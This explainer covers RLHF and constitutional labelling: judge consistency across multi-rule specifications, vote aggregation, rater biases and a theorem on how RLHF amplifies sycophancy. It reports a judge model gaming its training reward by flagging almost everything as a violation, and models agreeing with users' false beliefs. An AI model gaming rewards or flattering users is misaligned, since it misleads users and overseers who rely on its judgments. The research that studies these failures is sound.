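Which judge was strictest varied by case. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed the curriculum because everything in it was correct, but Claude failed it because leaving out two established theories made it less accurate. In a case about how a bank assesses loans, Claude was more lenient, while o3 objected that the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

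The researchers built these requests to force a trade-off, so the rates do not measure how often the Model Spec contradicts itself in ordinary use.

### How surrounding rules change a verdict

Zhang's judges read the whole specification at once, while a judge in Constitutional AI sees a single principle. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two procedures lead to the same verdict. The researchers reduced an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec to 57 one-line rules, such as "be warm" and "comply with applicable laws". Six judge models checked 500 exchanges, a third of which came from Zhang's stress test. Each judge saw the rules one at a time in separate calls. In another call, it saw all 57 together and gave a verdict on each, then an overall verdict. The researchers repeated every call five times.

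Judges were more lenient on a rule when they saw it among the others. The rate of reported violations changed significantly for 37 to 45 of the 57 rules, depending on the judge, and almost always fell. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as "be concise and conversational". But judges also became more lenient on the rules about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm and staying within an agreed scope of autonomy, both of which OpenAI says no user or developer can override.

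For example, an exhausted parent demanded a yes or no on whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant gave a typical dose and said that, in the parent's place, it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice. When given the full set of rules, it reported no major violations and passed the response on every rule.

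The lenient verdict may be right. Courts read a statute as a whole because one clause can limit another, and a rule that the assistant must be thorough can similarly justify excusing a long answer. Two of the published cases differ on which verdict seems right. In one, a passenger who felt "buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from her drunker husband, and the response told her to do so immediately. GPT-OSS-120B flagged the response when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but when given the full set of principles, it judged that the response encouraged safe behaviour. The stricter verdict seems right, since the couple could have stopped the car and called for help.

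In the other case, a user who felt that nothing was real wanted proof of being a living person. The response named the condition, recommended seeing a doctor if it persisted, and suggested physical tests, including gently triggering the gag reflex. When Gemma-4-31B was given only the rule on imminent harm, its reasoning wavered at length before it labeled the response a violation. Given all the rules, it passed the response as a mix of calming techniques and a referral, which is at least as reasonable. A judge shown only one rule may be more likely to look for a way the response could break it.

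Liao and colleagues also compared overall verdicts. They coded a violation as 1, "unsure" as ½ and no violation as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the set, so a consistent judge's verdict on a set C of K rules should equal the highest of its separate verdicts:

Y_C = max(Y₁, …, Y_K)

Anything else counts as multi-rule inconsistency. It rose from roughly 10–30% of exchanges with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. The judges' overall verdicts nearly always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they had given in the same call, so the difference arose when they applied each rule rather than when they combined the verdicts.

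### How much of this could be false alarms?

Taking the highest of many verdicts has a drawback: one mistaken flag is enough to decide the result. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, independently for each rule. The chance that K checks flag a response that breaks no rule is

1 − 0.98^K

A judge that read the full set perfectly would then appear inconsistent on 4% of clean cases with two rules, 18% with ten and 68% with 57. The rise in inconsistency with the number of rules is therefore weak evidence that long rulesets confuse judges.

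However, a uniform false-alarm rate does not fit the whole curve. A 2% rate predicts too little inconsistency for two rules. A 5% rate predicts 10% inconsistency for two rules but 95% for 57, which is more than any judge showed. If false alarms are the cause, they must cluster on certain rules or exchanges.

Random variation between calls is not the main explanation for the inconsistency. Liao and colleagues replaced each verdict with the median of its five repeats, so a flag counted only if it appeared at least three times. If the 2% were random errors, three errors in five would happen about once in 13,000 checks, and 57 rules together would flag only 0.4% of clean cases. But the medians gave nearly the same inconsistency as before.

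But taking the median doesn't remove a mistake that the judge makes on every call. A judge that takes "be curious" to require a follow-up question will fail a plain answer to a spelling question on all five calls. If such stable misreadings affected 2% of all combinations of rule and exchange, 57 checks could still flag 68% of clean cases. The study had no human verdicts, so the inconsistency rate doesn't show whether the judge overlooked a violation in the full set or wrongly reported one in a separate check.

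The changes on individual rules are harder to dismiss because they come from comparing verdicts on the same rule and the same 500 exchanges, without taking a maximum over other rules. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of responses in both settings, the difference would be zero, however long the list. The leniency therefore shows that surrounding rules change how judges apply a rule, whichever verdict is correct. People could judge a few hundred of the combinations on which the two verdicts differ to find out which is correct.

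### Prompting, training and rewriting

Asking the judge to be more systematic is the cheapest remedy. Liao and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that encouraged the judge to go through every rule and one that forced it to write down a verdict for each. These are the resulting inconsistency rates with all 57 rules:

| Judge | Plain | Encouraged | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
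| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Compared with the plain prompt, the forced list helped three judges and made two worse. Encouragement clearly helped three judges and made none clearly worse, but even the best result left 38% of verdicts inconsistent.

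A developer could also tell the judge which rules take priority. OpenAI's Model Spec has five levels of authority, which Liao's main experiments left out. Restoring them made three judges more consistent and two less so. Each judge either missed a violation of a top-level rule or reported one that no separate check supported in at least 20% of cases.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied models making their own choices instead of judging responses. They asked each model to rank 16 values, put the ranking into its instructions, and gave it moral dilemmas. The models' choices did not reliably follow their rankings, and Claude models' choices matched theirs less well with the ranking in the instructions than without it. The number of values may matter. In earlier work by Andy Liu's team, cited in the paper, such instructions improved the match by about 23% with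 three values but only about 4% with six.

Many models may have no firm ranking of values. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two values in the abstract, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A labelling procedure that accepts only A or B would record a decisive preference in each of these cases.

Training changes verdicts more than prompting does. Liao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma when its verdict on all the rules together matched the highest of the original model's verdicts on the individual rules. Inconsistency on new exchanges fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the single-rule verdicts, so Gemma did not become more consistent by changing the single-rule verdicts it was supposed to match.

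The same method also made the smaller Qwen3-8B more consistent, but afterwards it answered "yes, a violation" almost every time. This is an easy way to earn the reward. If separate checks flag most exchanges, as they would if checking 57 rules produced a few stable false alarms, a judge that always answers yes will usually be consistent with them. Such a judge is useless for training a policy because it fails good and bad responses alike. The researchers point out that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the full-set one. Choosing between these options requires deciding which verdicts to trust, and consistency alone is no reason to prefer either.

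The third remedy revises the rules and leaves the judge unchanged. RuleForge, the team's program for this, extends single-rule rewriting to a whole set of rules. One model amends the rules while another searches for exchanges where different readings of them still lead to different verdicts. The researchers ran it ten times and kept the two best-scoring rule sets. These made Gemma newly consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of unseen exchanges and newly inconsistent on 4.0%, so most of the inconsistency remained.

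Both revisions added rules about how the other rules relate. Under one of these rules, the user's explicit instructions come first in a conflict, followed by the safety and legal rules. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's own order, in which, for instance, no user can override the rule against encouraging self-harm. RuleForge had no record of that order because it worked from the list without levels of authority. Its automatic check found no departure from the original intent, and the researchers considered the result a valid reading of the unranked list. They also warn that people should check any ruleset the program produces. A developer who skipped that check would get more consistent judges but would also train the assistant to drop a safety rule whenever a user explicitly asked.

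### How votes become a label

Even if the judges apply every principle correctly, the label still depends on how the developer combines their votes. In another pair from Buyl's study, a user wants to meet a rich man online and use him for his money. In response A, the assistant admits to having little "personal experience with online dating" and advises the user to think about how they will feel afterwards. In response B, it only asks whether the user might be happier doing something else with their time. Five of the 21 principles favour A, including "be helpful" and "avoid harm". Two favour B, "avoid professional advice" and "avoid human-like identity", and the other 14 favour neither.

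| Method | Label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A, by five to two |
| Priority order with "avoid human-like identity" at the top | B |
| One principle drawn at random, as in Constitutional AI | 57% A on average |

The last figure assumes that a judge splits its probability evenly when the principle it draws is irrelevant, which gives A (5 + 14/2)/21 = 57%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.29. All of these methods are defensible, and they all use the same votes. A developer who never wants an assistant to pass as human has good reason to prefer B, since in A the assistant talks about its dating life. The rater and GPT-4o chose A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B.

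In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of combining principles matters. They reversed the direction of Constitutional AI, starting with people's choices between responses and having language models propose principles that would explain them. A model then used each principle to vote on each pair of responses, and the researchers combined the votes in five ways. They tested these methods on three datasets with six models, using up to 30 principles at a time, and repeated the tests with principles that a model had refined on examples.

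| Method | Labels matching people's choices | With refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model reads the whole list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |

With the original principles, the judge model and the majority vote produced the same label for 73.4% of pairs. These figures imply that the judge was right and the majority wrong on about 15% of all pairs, and the reverse on about 11%. Switching methods therefore changes more than a quarter of the labels but shifts accuracy by less than four points. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78.4% and nearly closed the gap in accuracy.

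A judge model that reads the whole list also has more freedom than a vote count, because it can ignore a vague principle or consider something that no principle mentions. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that some of the judge's success with the original principles came from its own preferences, not from the constitution. The votes also depend on which model is used. When two different models both found a principle applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% when one model was asked twice.

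Inferring from labels how raters combined the principles can mislead. A decision tree checks one principle at a time until it reaches a label at the end of a branch, called a leaf. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd d, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote of d principles exactly, while a fixed order of priority needs only 2d + 1. With 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 leaves compared with 59. Analysts keep trees small to make them readable and avoid fitting noise. A small tree will therefore tend to show raters following a strict ranking, even if they were weighing many considerations together.

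Clifford and colleagues suggest comparing methods and judge models before training, then sending the pairs whose labels change to people who can revise the principles. For the dating pair, those people could add one sentence on whether an assistant may claim human experience if that makes its advice more helpful.

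## What do raters bring in besides a judgment of quality?

The comparison of voting methods treated people's own choices as the standard. Besides quality, those choices depend on which people the developer recruited, surface features such as length, how each rater understood the instructions, and sometimes little more than chance. Developers who distrust their labels often collect more of them, but this removes only some of these influences.

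Suppose raters score a response from 0 to 100. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = quality + b + u + e

Here b is a leaning that the whole pool of raters shares, u is one rater's own lasting leaning relative to the pool's average, and e is a momentary error that would differ if the same rater scored the response again. If n raters each score the response m times, their average misses the true quality by b plus a random error with standard deviation

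√(σ_u²/n + σ_e²/(n·m))

where σ_u and σ_e are the standard deviations of u and e. With σ_u = 10 and σ_e = 15, five raters who score once leave a random error of 8.1 points. Asking the same five people 20 times each reduces it to 4.7, while asking 100 people once reduces it to 1.8 for the same number of labels. Neither changes b. If the whole pool overrates long responses by 5 points, a million more labels will overrate them by 5 points too.

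Many RLHF datasets contain only one label per pair, so the reward model averages labels across similar pairs. Averaging can't remove a bias that recurs in all those pairs.

### Who the raters are

The InstructGPT team screened its roughly 40 contractors for agreement with its own judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) recounts that the team generally rejected candidates who agreed less than 75% of the time, and that it answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's 2022 team largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

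Screening raters for agreement makes them more alike, which reduces σ_u, but it also moves the pool's shared leaning towards that of the researchers. High agreement among the raters who pass is partly a result of the screening. Because n counts raters, it stays at 40 however many labels those 40 people produce.

More recent datasets draw on a wider range of people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries talked with 21 models, most of them in about six conversations each. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The samples from the United States and Britain were representative of the census. Recruiting different people can change b in a way that collecting more labels from the old pool can't, though even PRISM used crowdworkers,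 who may differ from their neighbours in ways that a census doesn't record.

### Length and confidence

Of the twelve text features that Chen and colleagues measured in PRISM, length was the most strongly linked to ratings. A response that was one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Relevance to the prompt was associated with an increase of 3.69 points, and the use of lists and headings with an increase of 1.93. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" were associated with a decrease of 2.14 points, and words of caution made almost no difference.

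Raters' preference for longer answers is partly a correct judgment of quality, because some of them want more detail. In written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones.

But raters also seem to take length as a sign of other qualities. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, while the density of names and numbers had almost no link with how factual a response seemed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking's team, which similarly found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. A rater who lacks the time or knowledge to check a claim has to rely on such signs.

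Response length has a moderate overall effect on people's choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a model told to prefer the longer response matches about 57% of people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimate is about the same for PRISM and for Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise describes the length effect in human preferences as consistent but modest.

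Collecting more labels would measure this preference for longer responses more precisely but wouldn't reduce it, because most raters share it. Balancing response lengths in the data can make other errors more common. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that one such attempt more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted a longer response.

### Do raters prefer to hear that the user is right?

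Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is wrong. The classic evidence that raters encourage it comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and then fitted a model that predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Its effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses.

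In a second experiment, crowdworkers compared two responses to each of 266 misconceptions. One response corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed convincingly. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable response was not addressed to them. Some raters may have shared the misconception, and others may have found it hard to tell a good argument from a persuasive false one.

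Whether more raters would help depends on how often each one is right. If every rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the correction, a majority of five picks it 68% of the time and a majority of 25 picks it 85% of the time. If a persuasively written false answer lowers each rater's chance to 45%, those figures fall to 41% and 31%, so adding raters makes the result worse when the false answer is most convincing.

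Agreement with a user isn't always a fault, but the 2023 analysis of preference data did not separate deserved from undeserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in three datasets. A judge model first assessed whether the user's claim was valid, then rated how far each response endorsed it. On a sample of 299 responses, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human labellers' 92% of the time.

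| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was legitimate. For instance, when users made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable response led by more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On claims about morals or relationships that the judge model considered wrong, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

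These results weaken the idea that people reward flattery everywhere. They also show that collecting more votes of the same kind would do little to correct the bias, since raters' response to flattery differs so much between datasets. Chatbot Arena's users may often be judging replies to their own claims, which would give them a personal stake in the rating that paid raters lack. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

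### Opinions that change or were never there

People who are required to answer a question will answer it even if they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that when researchers asked people the same political questions months apart, many gave answers close to random. Social scientists call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is a view that someone forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate.

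Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked whether people scored similar items consistently in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

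In 44 cases from PRISM, one person gave different scores to an identical response from the same model to the same prompt, with an average difference of 35 points. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, including one participant's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, the same person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real view that had not yet settled.

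The researchers selected these 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. PRISM's participants also scored several responses side by side, so the greeting may have scored 50 in one conversation because another response was friendlier.

The PluriHarms comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words, and 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

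Extra labels reduce the noise from random answers, but the measured preference remains too weak. Suppose 30% of raters choose at random and the rest prefer response A by four to one. A then wins 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 71% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is 0.90 instead of 1.39. The reward model still ranks A first but underestimates how strongly people with an opinion prefer it. Constructed preferences average out only if the circumstances vary. If every rater sees the same wording in the same order, the effect of that wording and order is part of b.

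### Does filtering remove noise or a minority view?

Developers can try to remove inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater in PluriHarms and split the raters at the median. The ratio is the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by the variance expected if the same scores were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all themes.

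The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. The researchers report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Both figures probably overstate the effect of filtering. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% seems to come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. The verdict differed from the full pool's on 17 prompts when the raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the figure is based on that total, filtering changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

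That is still enough to matter, and it raises the question of which raters the filter removes. Suppose one rater, Ana, judges by topic, giving every prompt about drugs a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 30. Another, Ben, judges by apparent purpose, so in both themes he gives prompts that seem innocent a 20 and the others an 80. Ana's scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Ben's vary as much within themes as across them, so his ratio is about 1, the same as for someone who answers at random, even though he might give each prompt the same score again a week later.

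Ben is also more permissive, with an average of 50 to Ana's 60, so raters like him would help produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues found. Raters who answer at random would too, because they will average around 50 and look permissive if most raters consider most prompts harmful. The ratio therefore can't distinguish a careless rater from one with a considered minority view.

Asking raters to score some items twice can show whether their scores are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A rater who scores the same prompts low both times has a stable opinion, and dropping that rater would change whose views the labels represent.

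The researchers also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. This makes it less likely that the filter mainly removes one recognisable group, but it could still remove people who judge by purpose, since they may differ in age and politics. Nobody has yet shown that filtering by this ratio produces a better reward model.

### One word, several meanings

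Giving raters the same items again does not reveal that they interpret a criterion differently if each rater applies their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Written principles are ambiguous in the same way.

When raters mean different things by "better", collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of their combined preferences, but the combination may not match anyone's view. Suppose a user has lost their job. Response A explains unemployment benefits, B offers comfort and C lists steps to take. A third of raters look for information and rank the responses A, B, C. Another third look for comfort and rank them B, C, A. The rest look for practical steps and rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer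 B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent this cycle. Its best fit scores all three equally, as if nobody had a preference, and collecting more labels doesn't change that.

Raters may also disagree about the task itself. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could take this as a request to apply company policy, personal judgment or the community's standards. He suggests that this kind of vagueness may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Developers can test for it by asking a few raters to explain their choices, and then replace the vague wording with separate questions about accuracy, tone and usefulness.

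### Working conditions

A rater may judge the same response differently at the end of a distressing shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained strain systematically changes what raters reward. They predict that strained raters will favour responses that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. They offer no data that confirm this hypothesis. They cite public evidence of strain, such as repeated exposure to violent material, high workloads and little support, but it comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from preference ranking.

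Their argument about averaging holds whether or not the hypothesis is right. Let f be the share of labels that raters give under strain, and δ how much strain changes the probability of preferring one response. The overall preference then changes by f·δ. If f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, regardless of the number of labels.

Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of n and judgments within each group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, so these figures are illustrative.

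Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, some about grief, loneliness or crisis and some neutral. Their pilot would compare three versions of one open model from successive stages of training to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. A difference between the versions could have many causes, so it would not show that the raters were responsible. A direct test needs records that companies keep private, such as who labelled what, when, and after how many disturbing prompts. A company that already repeats items to check consistency could run this test with little extra work by placing one copy at the beginning of a shift and the other at the end. If scores don't change over a shift after allowing for topic and instructions, the hypothesis becomes much less convincing.

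### When a judge model supplies the labels

Fatigue and pay don't affect a judge model, but it still has leanings from its training. In the formula, one judge model counts as one rater, so sampling its verdict 20 times reduces e but not its lasting leaning, which enters every label in the dataset.

The order of the responses also influences raters. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed the winner in at least 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and up to 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. Random choices would give 50%, but DeepSeek's choices weren't random. When the article came before the summaries, nearly all of DeepSeek's reversals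 came from choosing whichever summary was first, next to the article.

The summaries were very similar and close in length, so they were hard to compare. Order effects are also easy to correct. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did with their judge, cancels the preference for a position, while collecting more labels in one fixed order does not. In the summary experiment, allowing ties and adding a reflection step together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%.

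A judge's preference for its own work is harder to remove. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with their sources hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the average rank from the other seven, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

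Because everyone ranked the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference. Simple favouritism towards a name can't explain it either, since revealing the authors slightly weakened the effect. But the author and the judge share the same knowledge, so a model may rank its own answer highly because the answer matches what it learned, whether or not that is correct. For a developer, this is at least as worrying as a preference for a familiar style, because the judge is likely to miss errors it would make itself.

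In Constitutional AI, both responses in a pair usually come from the same policy, so the judge can't favour one author over another, but it can still favour the response closer to what it would have written. As evidence, Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judge models gave higher ratings than people did to text that was predictable to the models.

Models don't always favour their own writing when they act as judges. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-OSS-120b, the only model in their study that both wrote and judged summaries. Its summaries closely resembled the others, so it had little distinctive style to recognise.

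A panel of judge models from different companies averages out leanings that only some of them have. This works less well if the judges are similar, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that judges favour models from their own family and even unrelated models that behave similarly. Nearly all judge models share some other leanings. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judge models' ratings of a response's verbosity correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. This suggests that people distinguish long answers from wordy ones better than judge models do.

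*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people with judge models on responses altered to be longer, vaguer or more flattering, among other changes. The models favoured the altered versions more than people did, especially the vague and sycophantic ones. Replacing human raters with models therefore doesn't remove human biases, and on these features it strengthened them.

### When does a leaning count as bias?

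A rater's leaning is a bias only relative to some standard. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, each with its own standard. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under "evidence", raters provide information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or a community's views. Under "authority", a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system should behave, much as a legislature does.

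| Role | A correct label is | Who should rate | Is disagreement a reason to remove a rater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would choose | People who judge as the designers do | Yes, if the rater often departs from the designers |
| Evidence about facts | The true answer | People with relevant knowledge | Only if it shows a lack of knowledge |
| Evidence about a community | A faithful reflection of its views | A representative sample | No |
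| Authority | What the group decides | A random, representative sample | No |

Whether to remove Ben, the rater who judges prompts by their purpose, depends on his role. If he is meant to stand in for designers who judge by topic, he does so poorly and they may remove him. If he is evidence about what the public considers harmful, removing him makes the estimate worse. If he has authority, removing him is like taking away someone's vote for siding with the minority.

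Whether a preference for long answers counts as an error also depends on the raters' role. It is an error if raters are supposed to recognise facts and mistake length for accuracy, but a finding if they are a sample of users saying what they like. Order effects count as bias in every role, because no designer, expert or voter wants a verdict to depend on which response came first.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's 2022 RLHF work as evidence because it relied on crowdworkers' own understanding. Constitutional AI combines the two roles, since the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, and the judge model supplies evidence from its training data about what their wording means. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant, a representative group of outsiders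 chooses the principles, so the judge model extends that group's judgment instead.

A company that screens raters for agreement with its staff can't then claim that the public decided. Coyne warns that such a claim would appear to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto raters who had no power to decide it.

He recommends dividing the labelling task and choosing a role for the raters in each part. For a medical answer, a developer might ask doctors whether the advice is correct, a representative sample of patients whether the tone is acceptable, and trained staff whether it follows company policy. If a doctor disagreed about the dose, that would be a reason to check the facts, while a patient's disagreement about the tone would count as one vote.

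## How does a small bias in the labels become a large one in the model?

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A policy trained on such choices can agree with users far more often than that, because it learns to raise a score rather than to match how often raters chose the agreeable response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

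### The amplification theorem

The proof starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's responses. (In the paper, β stands for the inverse of the KL penalty's weight, so a large β there means strong optimisation.)

Let g be any measurable behaviour. For sycophancy, g = 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and g = 0 if it corrects the belief. The average of g under the best policy is the starting policy's average of g · e^(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting policy's average of g leaves a covariance:

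change in g = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight e^(r/β) in those responses. The theorem holds for any trait, including agreement, length and refusals.

For a yes-or-no trait, the result is easier to read as odds. Let p be the share of the starting policy's responses that agree, m₁ the average weight of those responses, and m₀ the average weight of the ones that correct the user. Then

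new odds of agreeing = p/(1 − p) · m₁/m₀

Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. The starting policy agrees 40% of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.67. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies those odds by e^(0.20/0.1) ≈ 7.4, which raises them to about 5, so it agrees 83% of the time. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 55 and the best policy agrees 97% of the time. The multiplier is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, or (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), so the exponent is 1 when β = 1, 10 when β = 0.1 and 20 when β = 0.05.

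Optimisation cannot amplify a behaviour that the starting policy never shows. Shapira and colleagues say the effect also practically vanishes if the starting policy is confident enough to agree very rarely, but this holds only for mild optimisation. With the same reward gap, a starting policy that agrees 1% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time at β = 0.1 and 36% at β = 0.05.

### Weak optimisation and best-of-n

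When β is large compared with the differences in reward, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of averages:

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) · (average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers) / β

Under weak optimisation, the model agrees more often if agreeing answers score higher on average. In the example with β = 1, this formula predicts an increase of 4.8 percentage points, and the exact figure is 4.9. With β = 0.05, it predicts an increase of 96 points from a base of 40%, which is impossible because the total would exceed 100%.

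Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, with ranks in place of rewards. Let U(y) be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than y. Then

change in g = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

In the example, every agreeing answer scores higher than every correcting one, so best-of-n picks an agreeing answer unless all n candidates are corrections. The probability of picking an agreeing answer is therefore 1 − 0.6^n, which is 87% with four candidates and 98% with eight. A reward gap of 0.002 would give the same result, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Real scores also vary within each kind of answer, so a gap that small would have much less effect.

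### How rare high scores can reverse the direction

The example assumes that every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer another. The percentages would be the same if scores varied in the same way within both groups. They would change if the groups differed at the top of the range, as Shapira and colleagues show with a counterexample. In a version adapted to these numbers, agreeing answers score 0.20 and correcting answers score 0, except for one correction in a hundred that is so good it scores 1. Agreeing answers still score 0.19 higher on average.

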